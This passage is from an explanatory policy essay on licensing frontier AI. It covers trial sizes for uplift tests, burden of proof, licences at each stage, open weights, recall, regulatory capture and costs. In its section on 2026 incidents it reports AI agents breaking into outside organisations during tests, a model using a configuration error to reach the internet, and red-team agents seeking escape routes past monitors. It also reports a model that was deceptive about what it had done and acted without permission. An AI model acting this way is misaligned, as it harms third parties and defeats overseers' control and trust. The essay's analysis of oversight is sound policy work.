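In the 2025 laboratory trial, 6.6% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks. Suppose the law sets the threshold at a doubling of that rate, to 13.2%. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

$n = \frac{(z_1 + z_2)^2 \times [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two success rates. The value of *z*<sub>1</sub> is 1.96 if researchers accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and *z*<sub>2</sub> is 0.84 if they want an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. The result is:

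$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.1762}{0.004356} \approx 317$

The trial would need about 317 people per group, or 634 in total, compared with 153 in the 2025 trial. On the same schedule, they would together spend about 99,000 hours in the laboratory. The size of the trial depends heavily on where lawmakers draw the line. Detecting a fivefold increase, to 33%, would take only about 32 people per group, but detecting a rise of two percentage points would take about 2,750 per group.

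By the same formula, a trial of the size run in 2025 has only about a 28% chance of detecting a doubling of beginners' success. If the law treated "no significant difference" as a pass, about seven in ten models that caused such a doubling would pass. A developer could improve its odds of passing by running a smaller trial. So a licensing authority should set a minimum trial size, or judge models by the whole range of effects consistent with the results.

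The authority could also measure a more common outcome than finishing every task, such as completing a single step. This usually requires fewer participants, but it is less direct evidence that anyone could complete the whole process. Alternatively, the authority could run one large trial every year or two and use cheaper tests to judge whether later models are much stronger than those in the trial. OpenAI combines tests in a similar way. It runs automated tests on every model it covers and occasionally does "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies, to check that it is interpreting the automated results correctly.

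### Who should do the testing

Amodei warned that regulation without measurement would be a rubber stamp. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he asked Congress to fund measurement and enforcement together, and suggested paying for work at NIST and for a national research resource that would let more scientists study the risks. He said the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" and that it was hard to detect all of a system's bad behaviour without first releasing the system widely, which creates the risk.

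Blumenthal contrasted Anthropic's experts with the other company's graduate students and asked whether legislation should require testers to have certain qualifications. Amodei agreed that the level of expertise had to be very high, but he thought fixed requirements mattered less than a process that could change when a test turned out to be wrong. He compared the situation to the first years of flight, when nobody knew much about why planes crashed.

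A test of uplift needs different people for different jobs, though both men treated expertise as something testers either have or lack. Experts should write the tasks and judge the results. The participants should resemble the people the threshold is about, so a test of help for novices needs novices. Graduate students may be suitable participants even if they are poor judges of whether a model's advice on viruses is dangerous. A law could require qualified judges without requiring every participant to have a doctorate.

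At present, companies mostly judge their own models. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outsiders test a model's capabilities if OpenAI decides that the model needs deeper testing and suitable testers are available. The people involved work for a company that loses money when a release is late, though many of them may be careful and honest. Blumenthal told the July hearing that economic pressure leads companies to cut corners.

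Testing a frontier model costs far less than training one, so a regulator would not need to match developers' spending. Russell told senators that about $10 billion a month was going into start-ups working on artificial general intelligence, and that no government agency could match the resources behind these systems. That is a good reason not to expect a regulator to build frontier models. Its more serious problems in testing them would be hiring people who understand the models and getting access to versions without safeguards. A law could require developers to provide that access.

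Britain and the United States already have public bodies that test models. Britain's AISI has no legal power to stop a release. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST set up to test models under voluntary agreements with developers. Early access to models under President Trump's June 2026 executive order is also voluntary.

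These bodies could do much of a licensing authority's technical work. To make their results binding, lawmakers would have to give them a right of access, a deadline, and a threshold clear enough for a developer to challenge the decision.

Amodei expected even good testers to approve a dangerous model at least once, "and unfortunately, perhaps repeatedly", so he wanted a way to recall or modify models afterwards. All three witnesses in July also supported a duty to report serious failures, like the one in aviation. Such reports would help testers as well as the public. If a model passed a safety test for hacking and then broke into a real company, officials would learn that the test was too easy.

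### When a developer "cannot rule out" a capability

Astra's cyber classification was in doubt for 25 days, from the publication of OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August until *Path to Astra* confirmed it on 1 September. During that time, Astra would have been covered by a law that applied unless the developer could rule out the capability, but not by a law that required proof of it.

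The difference between the two rules is even clearer in biology. In the 2025 laboratory trial, the plausible effects ranged from a large drop in beginners' success to a success rate 2.6 times that of beginners using only the internet. If the legal line were again a doubling, an authority that had to prove the models were over it would fail, because the trial found no significant increase, and the models would go unregulated. A developer that had to prove they were under it would also fail, because the success rate could plausibly more than double, and the models would need a licence.

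The best argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they have the model, the money and most of the information. If the authority has to prove danger, a company also has a reason not to look for it. Alder could run a small trial, find nothing significant and release its model. If Alder had to rule the danger out, it would have a reason to run a larger trial and find the best people to work on it. In Russell's example of nuclear power, the burden was on the reactor's designer, who had to show that the design met the safety requirement.

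The main objection is that nobody can prove a model will never do something. If test results are only a lower bound on what a model can do, as OpenAI believes, no number of tests will establish an upper bound. A strict duty to rule out danger would probably cover every frontier model. OpenAI came close to this in its own planning in December 2025, when it began evaluating each new model as though it could reach the High level in cybersecurity.

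Lawmakers could make the duty achievable by defining "rule out" in numbers. For instance, Alder might have to show that the 95% confidence interval for its model's effect lies entirely below a doubling of beginners' success. If the model made no difference, a trial with about 222 people in each group would have an 80% chance of meeting that standard. Such a trial would be expensive but possible for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. Cheaper tests may be enough when a model is clearly weak. OpenAI says some of its evaluations can help rule out a capability, although a high score on them does not prove that the model has it.

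The burden of proof should depend on what the authority wants to do. Unresolved doubt can justify precautions that Alder may later drop, but the authority should refuse a licence only if it has positive evidence of danger and evidence that the safeguards are inadequate. It should also have to finish its own tests by a fixed date, because otherwise officials could keep a model off the market indefinitely by never resolving the doubt.

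## Should a licence be needed before training, internal use or release?

A licence required only before release would not have covered the worst AI security incidents of 2026, which happened while companies were training or testing models. A licence to train would have covered them, but officials cannot know before training what a model will be able to do. The law therefore needs different checks at different stages. An authority can judge the developer's security before training, then judge the model before staff start using it and again before customers do. Publishing a model's parameters calls for the strictest check, because nobody can undo it.

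### The stages at which a licence could apply

When Ossoff asked in May 2023 whether the law should forbid a capability "in potential" or only its harmful use, Altman said he wanted limits on both. The Senate Judiciary Committee's record shows that Ossoff had in mind a rule that nobody could "deploy or execute code capable of X", while Altman spoke of limits on "a deployed model".

Ossoff's word "execute" would cover a company that runs a model on its own computers, but Altman's answer covers only deployed models, so it would not limit a model that a company had trained but not yet offered to anyone. OpenAI had waited more than six months between training GPT-4 and deploying it.

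Later that morning Hawley asked about an open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman said a pause set by the calendar was the wrong approach and that the important things were audits, red teaming and safety standards "that a model needs to pass before training". There is no model to test before training, but an authority could test the developer's previous model and inspect its security. Altman said OpenAI saw no reason to fear that training its next model would itself be dangerous, though he added that this "may happen".

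Marcus had signed the letter, but he cared more about delaying deployment until developers had good safety cases. He agreed with Hawley that deployment meant making a model available to the public. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines it more broadly, to include applying a model to certain real-world tasks. Under that definition, Alder, the hypothetical developer, deploys a model as soon as its engineers use it to write the company's software. Legislators would have to specify which definition a licensing law uses.

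Developers already distinguish between these stages in their own policies. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, praised the first version of OpenAI's framework for setting separate thresholds for deployment and further training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development as well as deployment. In November 2026, OpenAI said a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment.

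The table shows what a public authority could do at each stage.

| Stage | What the authority could examine | What a refusal could prevent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer's security, plans and previous model | Training in a place that cannot contain or protect the model | The model turns out more dangerous than anyone expected |
| During training | Saved copies of the unfinished model | Further training of a model with dangerous abilities | A thief steals a saved copy |
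| Before internal use | The model's abilities and behaviour, and the systems it could reach | Staff giving wide access to a model that exceeds its instructions | An accident happens earlier, during training |
| Before release to customers | The model's abilities and its safeguards | Misuse by customers | Theft, or an accident inside the company |
| Before publishing the parameters | What people could do with the model after removing its safeguards | Permanent spread of a dangerous model | Someone else publishes a similar model |

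### Tests during training

In his written testimony of July 2023, Amodei asked for tests "at regular checkpoints" during training, so that developers could deal with dangerous abilities before training had gone too far. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters that the developer saves partway through training.

Suppose Alder's main training run takes 100 days, the law requires a test every 20 days, and each test takes three days. If Alder has to pause training for each test, the four tests before the end of the run add 12 days. If it can keep training during the tests, they cause no delay, but a dangerous ability that appeared just after one checkpoint could go unreported for 23 days.

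Unfinished models are also hard to test. Much of a model's skill at using software and reasoning at length comes from post-training, which happens after the main run. A copy saved on day 40 might fail a hacking test that the finished model would pass easily. Testers could give each copy some post-training first, but this would make the tests slower and more expensive. Amodei did not say how often to test or what result should stop a run.

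He wrote that because AI systems are so hard to control, rigorous standards might cause a "substantial slowdown" in AI development, and that this might be necessary. He hoped instead that companies would race to be the first able to deploy the next generation of models safely.

By November 2026 Amodei wanted government to have more power over training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argued that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how carefully its developer trains it, and on whether the developer is willing or obliged to hold it back "when something looks wrong". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he proposed mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), public agencies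 or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests, and the law would allow the training or use of a model to be blocked if its abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safety.

Compared with a full licensing system, Amodei's 2023 proposal mainly lacked the power to block training. He still rejected a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control, and said he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to do so.

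### Internal use and the waiting period

A company can use a new model in its own research long before releasing it to customers. If the model helps to build a better one, which then helps to build the next, abilities could grow faster than anyone can test them. Amodei therefore proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successors. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a "control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

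The comparison fits because a fixed wait has more effect as development speeds up. If it takes *c* days to build each generation of models and the law adds a wait of *w* days, the number of generations a year is:

$\text{generations a year} = \frac{365}{c + w}$

Suppose Alder takes 180 days to build each generation of models. Adding a 90-day wait to each generation would reduce its output from about 2 generations a year to 1.4. If AI did so much of the work that a generation took only 30 days to build, the same wait would reduce output from about 12 a year to 3. With that wait, Alder could not complete more than about 4 generations a year, however fast the models worked.

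Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days, which would allow up to 26 generations a year. That is far weaker than the rule Amodei wants for the whole industry. Either rule would slow Alder less than the formula implies if Alder could keep using its older models during the wait. Officials would also have to decide what counts as helping to build a successor.

The waiting period addresses a different danger from the biological and cyber thresholds, because a model could be excellent at AI research without being able to help anyone make a weapon. But faster AI development leaves less time to test the next model for weapons skills, so the wait would help with the biological and cyber dangers too.

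### Why nobody can take back an open-weight model

At the July hearing, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Amodei said that a company that controls its model can monitor how people use it, cut off a user who abuses it, alter the model, and change what it will do. A developer gives up that control by publishing the model's parameters. After an uncontrolled release, he said, "It's entirely out of your hands."

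Suppose Alder discovers three months after release that its model gives useful advice on a dangerous pathogen. If the model runs only on Alder's own computers, the company can block the advice for everyone that afternoon. It can't do this if it has published the parameters, because anyone can keep the old version even after Alder publishes a safer one. Bengio pointed out that people can also retrain a published model for a harmful task very cheaply, even if the original training cost $100 million.

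Blumenthal cited Meta's LLaMA, about which he and Hawley had written to the company. He said Meta had released the first version without much consideration of risk. The second version came with more documentation of safety work, but he suspected that business decisions were driving Meta's choices. He also said that a group had already altered Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make sexual images of people without their consent.

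None of the three witnesses told him that the models published by then were a serious danger. Amodei was worried about larger future models but said he might not object to those already published. He wanted senators to challenge supporters of openness to find ways of publishing models whose safeguards are harder to remove.

Bengio went further and said governments could stop companies from releasing more large pretrained models. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, who had asked whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were software. Russell compared publishing a dangerous model to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets, and thought the seller should bear some liability if a customer made a bomb.

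The case for openness is also strong, and Bengio had made it throughout his career. Open code speeds up science, and he thought only a tiny minority of it was dangerous. Researchers who have a model's parameters can study how it works and look for faults without asking the developer. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Altman had told Ossoff that he did not want the law to stop the open-source community, and Amodei thought the benefits of some small and medium-sized open models might outweigh their risks.

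These benefits justify testing open-weight models instead of banning them. Amodei took roughly this position in July 2026. Shepard and Eastland, in *Anthropic's Amodei rejects open model ban, calls for testing*, report that he was answering claims that Anthropic supported a ban. The debate followed a surprise breakthrough by Moonshot, a Chinese start-up. NVIDIA's head, Jensen Huang, also warned against an American crackdown on open-weight models.

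The leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks that month, according to AISI. If the gap stays that small, refusing a licence to a closed model may delay public access to its abilities by only about half a year. An American authority could refuse to let an American company publish a model's parameters, but it could not stop a Chinese company from putting a similar model online.

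The authority could still make mistakes less likely by requiring a developer to offer the model through its own computers first, where it could watch for misuse and correct faults. The developer could publish the parameters only after a period without serious problems. Before publication, testers would need to remove the model's safeguards and retrain it, as a hostile user could.

### Theft before release

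Stealing a model's parameters has much the same result as releasing them openly, except that only the thief and the thief's associates may have a copy. A licence to release the model does not protect against theft. It might even leave the most dangerous models exposed, because a model too dangerous to release is also worth stealing, and its parameters would still be on the developer's servers if the licence were refused.

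Amodei asked senators in 2023 for "stringent cybersecurity standards" on how companies store frontier models. He counted finished models as part of the AI supply chain, along with chips and the machines that make them, and said they could leave the country through "cybertheft or uncontrolled release". At the hearing he imagined a state, a criminal or a rogue organisation stealing a system that had cost millions of dollars, perhaps one day billions, to train. In testimony to the House of Representatives, Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, also asked Congress to restrict exports of certain models' parameters. Such restrictions could stop a company from sending a model to a foreign partner, but they would do little against a thief already breaking the law.

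Model parameters need protection as soon as they become valuable, which happens during training. This is a good reason to inspect security before training starts, when a developer such as Alder can still fix a weakness without having a dangerous model on its servers. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to improve this protection. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay.

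### What a release-only licence would have missed in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber test. METR, which investigated, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI learned only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

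On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed similar failures, in which three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. InfoCom reports that an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. "Unauthorised activity" can cover much less than a break-in, so the agents did not necessarily break into all of them.

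A release licence would not have applied to these tests or to the training run, even if some of the models involved were already on sale, because it regulates what a company offers to others. These incidents came from what the companies themselves did with models. OpenAI's framework for complying with Californian and European rules has a similar limit. It covers released models, but it covers models in internal use only in some cases, when the risk is that they will get around human oversight.

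Requiring a licence before training might plausibly have prevented some of the incidents if inspectors had found the errors first, but this is far from certain because OpenAI's own engineers had missed them.

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed some of their work, although no authority had ordered them to. OpenAI's training pauses followed the incidents, and it cancelled a release because of its own test results. Anthropic described its delay as a precaution.

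| When | Decision | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI keeps its largest planned training run of this kind on hold | Until 28 August |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Late September | OpenAI cancels the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent for that version |
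| November | Anthropic delays the main training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |

*Reinforcement learning*, the kind of training OpenAI paused in the summer, rewards a model for completing tasks, which often involve using software. A model can therefore do damage outside the company during this training if its training environment is not secure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) says that OpenAI used the two-week pause to strengthen its research systems and expand monitoring.

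During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI found no route that agents could easily use without its monitors detecting them. It repaired the weaknesses and resumed training without internet access on 1 October.

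The pauses show that a company can stop training quickly when it wants to, but OpenAI decided for itself when its systems were safe enough to start again. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its product safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. A licensing authority could have required that verification before training resumed.

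OpenAI has also complained that pausing puts it at a disadvantage when it does not know whether competitors follow comparable standards. It wants common standards so that careful companies do not fall behind, but its proposal does not specify how to enforce them.

OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is a case where a release licence could have worked. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. An authority could have refused a licence on the same evidence if OpenAI had wanted to release the model anyway. But OpenAI hoped to train the underlying model further, and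 a release licence would not have covered that.

### Safety cases before training

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers write a safety case before they continue training a frontier model with reinforcement learning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries and describes it as a way to show that a system is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI would apply it earlier, to training.

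According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, Alder's safety case would have to explain how Alder avoids rewarding the model for cheating, how it prevents the model from escaping, and how it would notice bad behaviour. Alder would also keep records that nobody can alter afterwards, so that investigators could reconstruct an incident.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes how a company would make the decision. Several senior people, such as the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would be accountable for the safety case and any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, training would stop automatically.

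These rules are sensible and could make up much of a training licence. A safety case suits the stage before training because it does not depend on predicting exactly what a model will be able to do. Alder can argue that its barriers would hold even if the model turned out to be a very good hacker, and inspectors can test the barriers with the best existing model.

But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to train the model. A licence would give at least one public official a veto too. The September proposal also did not cover staff use of models or the release of models to customers. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, since each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour. By November it said it had introduced safety cases and was asking for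 stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

### Recall and kill switches

The "kill switch" and compulsory recall that Russell proposed in 2023 were meant for systems that had already gone wrong.

An off switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to find that its own agents were probably behind it. For its more capable models, it now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers. A licensing authority could make such a time limit compulsory and test it with drills.

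The switch should operate when a model first tries to leave the company's systems. Russell wanted it for self-replication, among other events, but if a model has already copied itself to computers that the developer does not control, shutting down the original leaves the copies running.

Recall works better for hosted models than for most products. As Connecticut's attorney general, Blumenthal had found that many consumers ignored recalls, so he wanted "a cop on the AI beat" to enforce them. If a model runs only on Alder's computers, Alder can withdraw it from all its customers at once without any action on their part. But recalling an open-weight model depends on every person with a copy choosing to delete it.

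Russell wanted the company to keep a recalled system off the market until it could show that the system would never break the rule again. He expected this to make developers study their models more carefully, because a long recall could put them out of business. But nobody can prove that a present-day model will never break a rule, so his standard would turn most recalls into permanent bans. An authority might hesitate to recall a model that hospitals and banks use every day. Amodei suggested that officials should also be able to order changes to a model, which would give them a milder option, such as making the developer block one function until new tests show that the repair works.

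Recall would not have dealt with the 2026 incidents that involved models still in research, because those models were not on the market. It also depends on the authority hearing about the failure, which is why Russell said a duty to report incidents had to come first. Withdrawing a model also does not erase answers its users have already saved.

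## Would licensing protect the public or the largest companies?

Licensing could protect both the public and the largest companies, depending on how Congress wrote the law. If it covered only the most expensive models, few small developers would need a licence. But the few companies that did would also be the licensing agency's main source of technical knowledge, and they would have a strong incentive to influence its rules. The risk that the largest companies would gain too much influence over the agency is therefore more serious than the cost to start-ups. The Constitution may also limit licensing, especially for open-weight models.

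### Concentration and capture

Cory Booker told the May 2023 hearing that it was "really terrifying" how few companies controlled so much of people's lives. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he says that Microsoft backed OpenAI, Google backed Anthropic, and Google had a chatbot of its own. Altman replied that few companies would be able to train the leading models anyway, because of the resources required. He saw dangers in this but also a benefit, since the government would have fewer companies to watch.

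Hawley returned to the subject at the July hearing. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he asked Amodei about press reports that Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of at least 10%. Amodei said this sounded broadly correct and that Google controlled no board seats. Hawley said his "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI and acted like governments.

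A small group of companies is easier to supervise, but the companies can also agree more easily on what they want from the supervisor. *Regulatory capture* occurs when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Marcus warned Peter Welch that a new agency might only appear to act, while its rules kept out small competitors. Blumenthal, who wanted an agency, also said that rules can "enable the big guys to get bigger".

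Richard Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to plead for regulation. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) treated the companies' lobbying for licences as regulatory capture already under way. They expected a licensing system to give AI companies more power in policy debates by letting them dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders.

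Altman, who had asked one Senate committee for licensing in 2023, told another in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. His change of mind is evidence against the idea that any licence would benefit OpenAI, since the company would then have had reason to keep asking for one. It does not rule out self-interest, because a company can want a light licence that it helped to design and still oppose a strict one.

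Evidence from other kinds of licence is mixed. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) cites research linking political spending by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state will license health-care occupations, and a 2015 White House report that found occupational licensing reduces employment in the licensed jobs. But studies of previously unregulated health occupations found that licensing improved the quality of service. Capture by the licensed industry is therefore a real risk, but a licence can still protect the public.

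ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, calls for an independent agency designed to reduce the risk. The president would nominate a panel of commissioners to lead it and the Senate would confirm them, with neither party holding more than a bare majority of seats. Their terms would be staggered so that no president could quickly replace them all. Congress could add public hearings, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already holds on some reactor licences.

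ControlAI's plan for funding the agency is riskier. The companies would pay fees, as drug makers have paid the Food and Drug Administration since 1992. Fees save taxpayers money and pay for more reviewers, but they make the agency depend on the companies. Guha and colleagues report that the median review of a drug application took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. The median for standard applications was 10.1 months in 2018, and researchers thought some of the time saved might come from accepting less evidence. Congress could set the AI fees in law and pay them into the general budget, so that the agency's income would not depend on pleasing licence holders.

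### The right to sue

Hawley proposed a right to sue, including through class actions, instead of an agency, but it could also act as a check on one. Victims could still go to court if a captured agency ignored their complaints, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents that the agency never requested. Hawley thought the threat alone would change behaviour, and asked how IBM would like someone to sue it for $100 billion. By July he and Blumenthal had introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal shield that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post.

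This check works for harms with an identifiable victim and cause, such as a defamatory answer or bad medical advice. It is much weaker for biological and cyber attacks, because the victims may never find out whether the attacker used a model, or which one.

Licensing might also block the lawsuits. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that patients generally cannot use state law to sue over the design of a medical device that has passed the federal government's strictest review. A year later it allowed a state-law suit over a prescription drug, because the statutes were worded differently. If Congress wanted lawsuits to serve as a check on a licensing agency, it would have to state in the law that holding a licence is no defence.

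### What a small developer would pay

Most of the cost of a licence is the same for companies of any size. A biology trial, for example, needs the same number of participants whoever runs it. If one application costs $5 million in tests, staff and lawyers, that is 1% of the cost of a $500 million model for Alder, the hypothetical developer, but 71% of the chip budget of a company that spends $7 million on chips.

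A high threshold solves most of this problem. At 2024 prices, 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost about $70 million in chip rental, so the invented application would add about 7% to the smallest licence holder's chip bill. ControlAI proposes a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, which cost only about $7 million to reach. Altman told Welch that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would achieve that better than ControlAI's.

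Two other parts of ControlAI's proposal would affect much smaller organisations. It would require a "compute license" for data centres capable of 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, the theoretical speed of about 320 NVIDIA A100 chips. A university might own that many. It would also require an "application license" for anyone building a product on a licensed model. A two-person company that used Alder's model to schedule hospital appointments would have to declare its product's purpose and sector. Approval would be automatic if the product closely resembled an existing one, but thousands of small companies would still have to apply.

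Congress could drop those two licences, or limit them to large operators, and keep the licence for training. It could also base fees on revenue or training budget, and pay for some tests itself. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* raises a different concern, that licensing is insufficient oversight if it applies only above a certain scale of capabilities. That is right about the many harms from ordinary products, but other laws can deal with those, so a frontier licence does not have to.

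Even with a high threshold, licensing could leave more products dependent on the same few models. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that attackers can exploit a flaw in a popular model in every product that uses it. If many employers screen applicants with the same model, an applicant it rejects may be turned down by all of them. Both problems already existed without licensing in 2023, when thousands of products used GPT-3.5. Licensing would make them worse only if it kept out companies that would otherwise have offered a real alternative.

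### Enforcement and expertise

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that licensing would not work, because malicious developers would ignore it. Governments could monitor data centres, but as training gets cheaper the monitoring would have to become more intrusive. Their example is Falcon, a leading open-weight model in 2023, which took 384 A100 chips and 60 days to train. They estimate it cost less than $1 million.

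Falcon is a weak example against licensing frontier models. The chips used to train it could perform at most about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in 60 days, about one-sixteenth of even ControlAI's threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a rule limited to the most powerful models might be more feasible, but say it would gain only a few years. They cite the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard, which fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. At that pace, a $100 million model would cost $1 million after about eight and a half years. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the same fall would take just over four years.

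A few years could still be valuable if governments used them to screen DNA orders and repair software. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort directly into such defences. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they again favoured making society more resilient over restricting who may build models.

Opponents of licensing make two main claims that conflict: that it would protect the largest companies from competition, and that developers could easily ignore it. A law that is easily ignored will not give those companies much protection. Both claims can be true only if honest small companies obey the law while criminals and foreign developers do not, which is a real danger if the licensing threshold is low. If the threshold is high, very few honest small companies would need a licence, and few criminals could afford to train the models the law covers.

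Blumenthal raised a more practical worry when he told the witnesses that for every success in government regulation "you can think of five failures". Guha and colleagues agree that hiring and keeping technical staff would be difficult, but they cite the Food and Drug Administration as an agency that has learned to license AI. It approved its first medical device using AI in 1995 and had approved 950 by August 2024. Those devices do narrow tasks, such as reading a particular kind of scan, so they are much easier to test than a general-purpose model.

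The Food and Drug Administration's experience is most useful for handling updates. A developer may change a model many times a year, and requiring a new approval each time would overwhelm any agency. The FDA has explored letting a medical device maker describe some future changes in its first application and then make them without applying again. An AI agency could do the same for minor changes, but require new tests when a developer gives its model a new tool or more training in biology.

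Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) suggests that government could learn about AI risks by requiring companies to report serious incidents and by overseeing outside auditors, without greatly expanding its staff. That would help, but the companies pay the auditors, so an authority that can refuse a licence needs enough experts of its own to tell when an auditor is wrong.

### Competition with China

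Asked about the perils of a new agency, Altman first said it could slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Graham thought no international system would work without dealing with China. During discussion of a six-month pause, Blumenthal said the world would not wait.

How far a licence would set back the United States depends on the stage at which it applies and how long a decision takes. Marcus thought the country needed to continue research to keep pace with foreign rivals, but he distinguished this from release to a hundred million people. A licence required only for release would delay the income that pays for research, though it would not slow the research directly. Requiring one before training could slow research too.

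The leading open-weight models, some of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks in mid-2026. A review as long as the 10.1-month median for drugs would last longer than that lead. A review limited to 30 days would use up between a seventh and a quarter of it, and less if the authority began testing before training ended. Congress would therefore need to set a fixed deadline for reviews if it wants to license models and preserve the lead.

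In July 2023, Amodei proposed slowing competitors as well, by tightening control of the AI supply chain to give the United States "breathing room" to impose strict rules on its own developers. This would work only if the controls were effective and rivals didn't find ways to do more with fewer chips. But preventing theft would clearly help. If a Chinese group stole Alder's model, the United States would immediately lose its lead on that model, so a licence that forced Alder to improve its security could protect the lead as well as the public.

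Since August 2023, China has required security assessments and official filings for many generative AI services offered to the public. Those rules deal largely with political content, so they don't show that China would match American limits on biology or hacking, but they do show that a government can demand checks before release and still have a competitive AI industry.

### Reactors, aircraft, medicines and pathogens

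Graham compared an AI licence to one for a nuclear plant, Amodei compared AI models to cars and aeroplanes, and Marcus compared them to medicines. The law on dangerous pathogens offers another comparison. The table shows what each American system licenses, the standard it uses and the evidence that came before it.

| System | What needs permission | Standard | When the rules and the evidence came |
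|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Building and running a reactor; holding nuclear material | A limit on the yearly chance of a core accident, which by Russell's account fell from one in 10,000 to one in 10 million | Commercial licensing began in the 1950s; the first full estimate of accident risk came in 1975 |
| Aircraft | Each design, each aircraft, pilots and airlines | At most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour | Federal licensing began in 1926, 23 years after the first powered flight; the figure came decades later |
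| Medicines | Selling a product for stated uses | Evidence of safety and of effectiveness, normally from controlled trials | Safety review began in 1938; proof of effectiveness became compulsory in 1962 |
| Dangerous pathogens | Possessing, using or transferring listed organisms and toxins | Whether the organism is on the list, plus security rules and checks on staff | Rules on transfers followed a 1995 case of plague bacteria bought by mail; rules on possession followed the 2001 anthrax letters |

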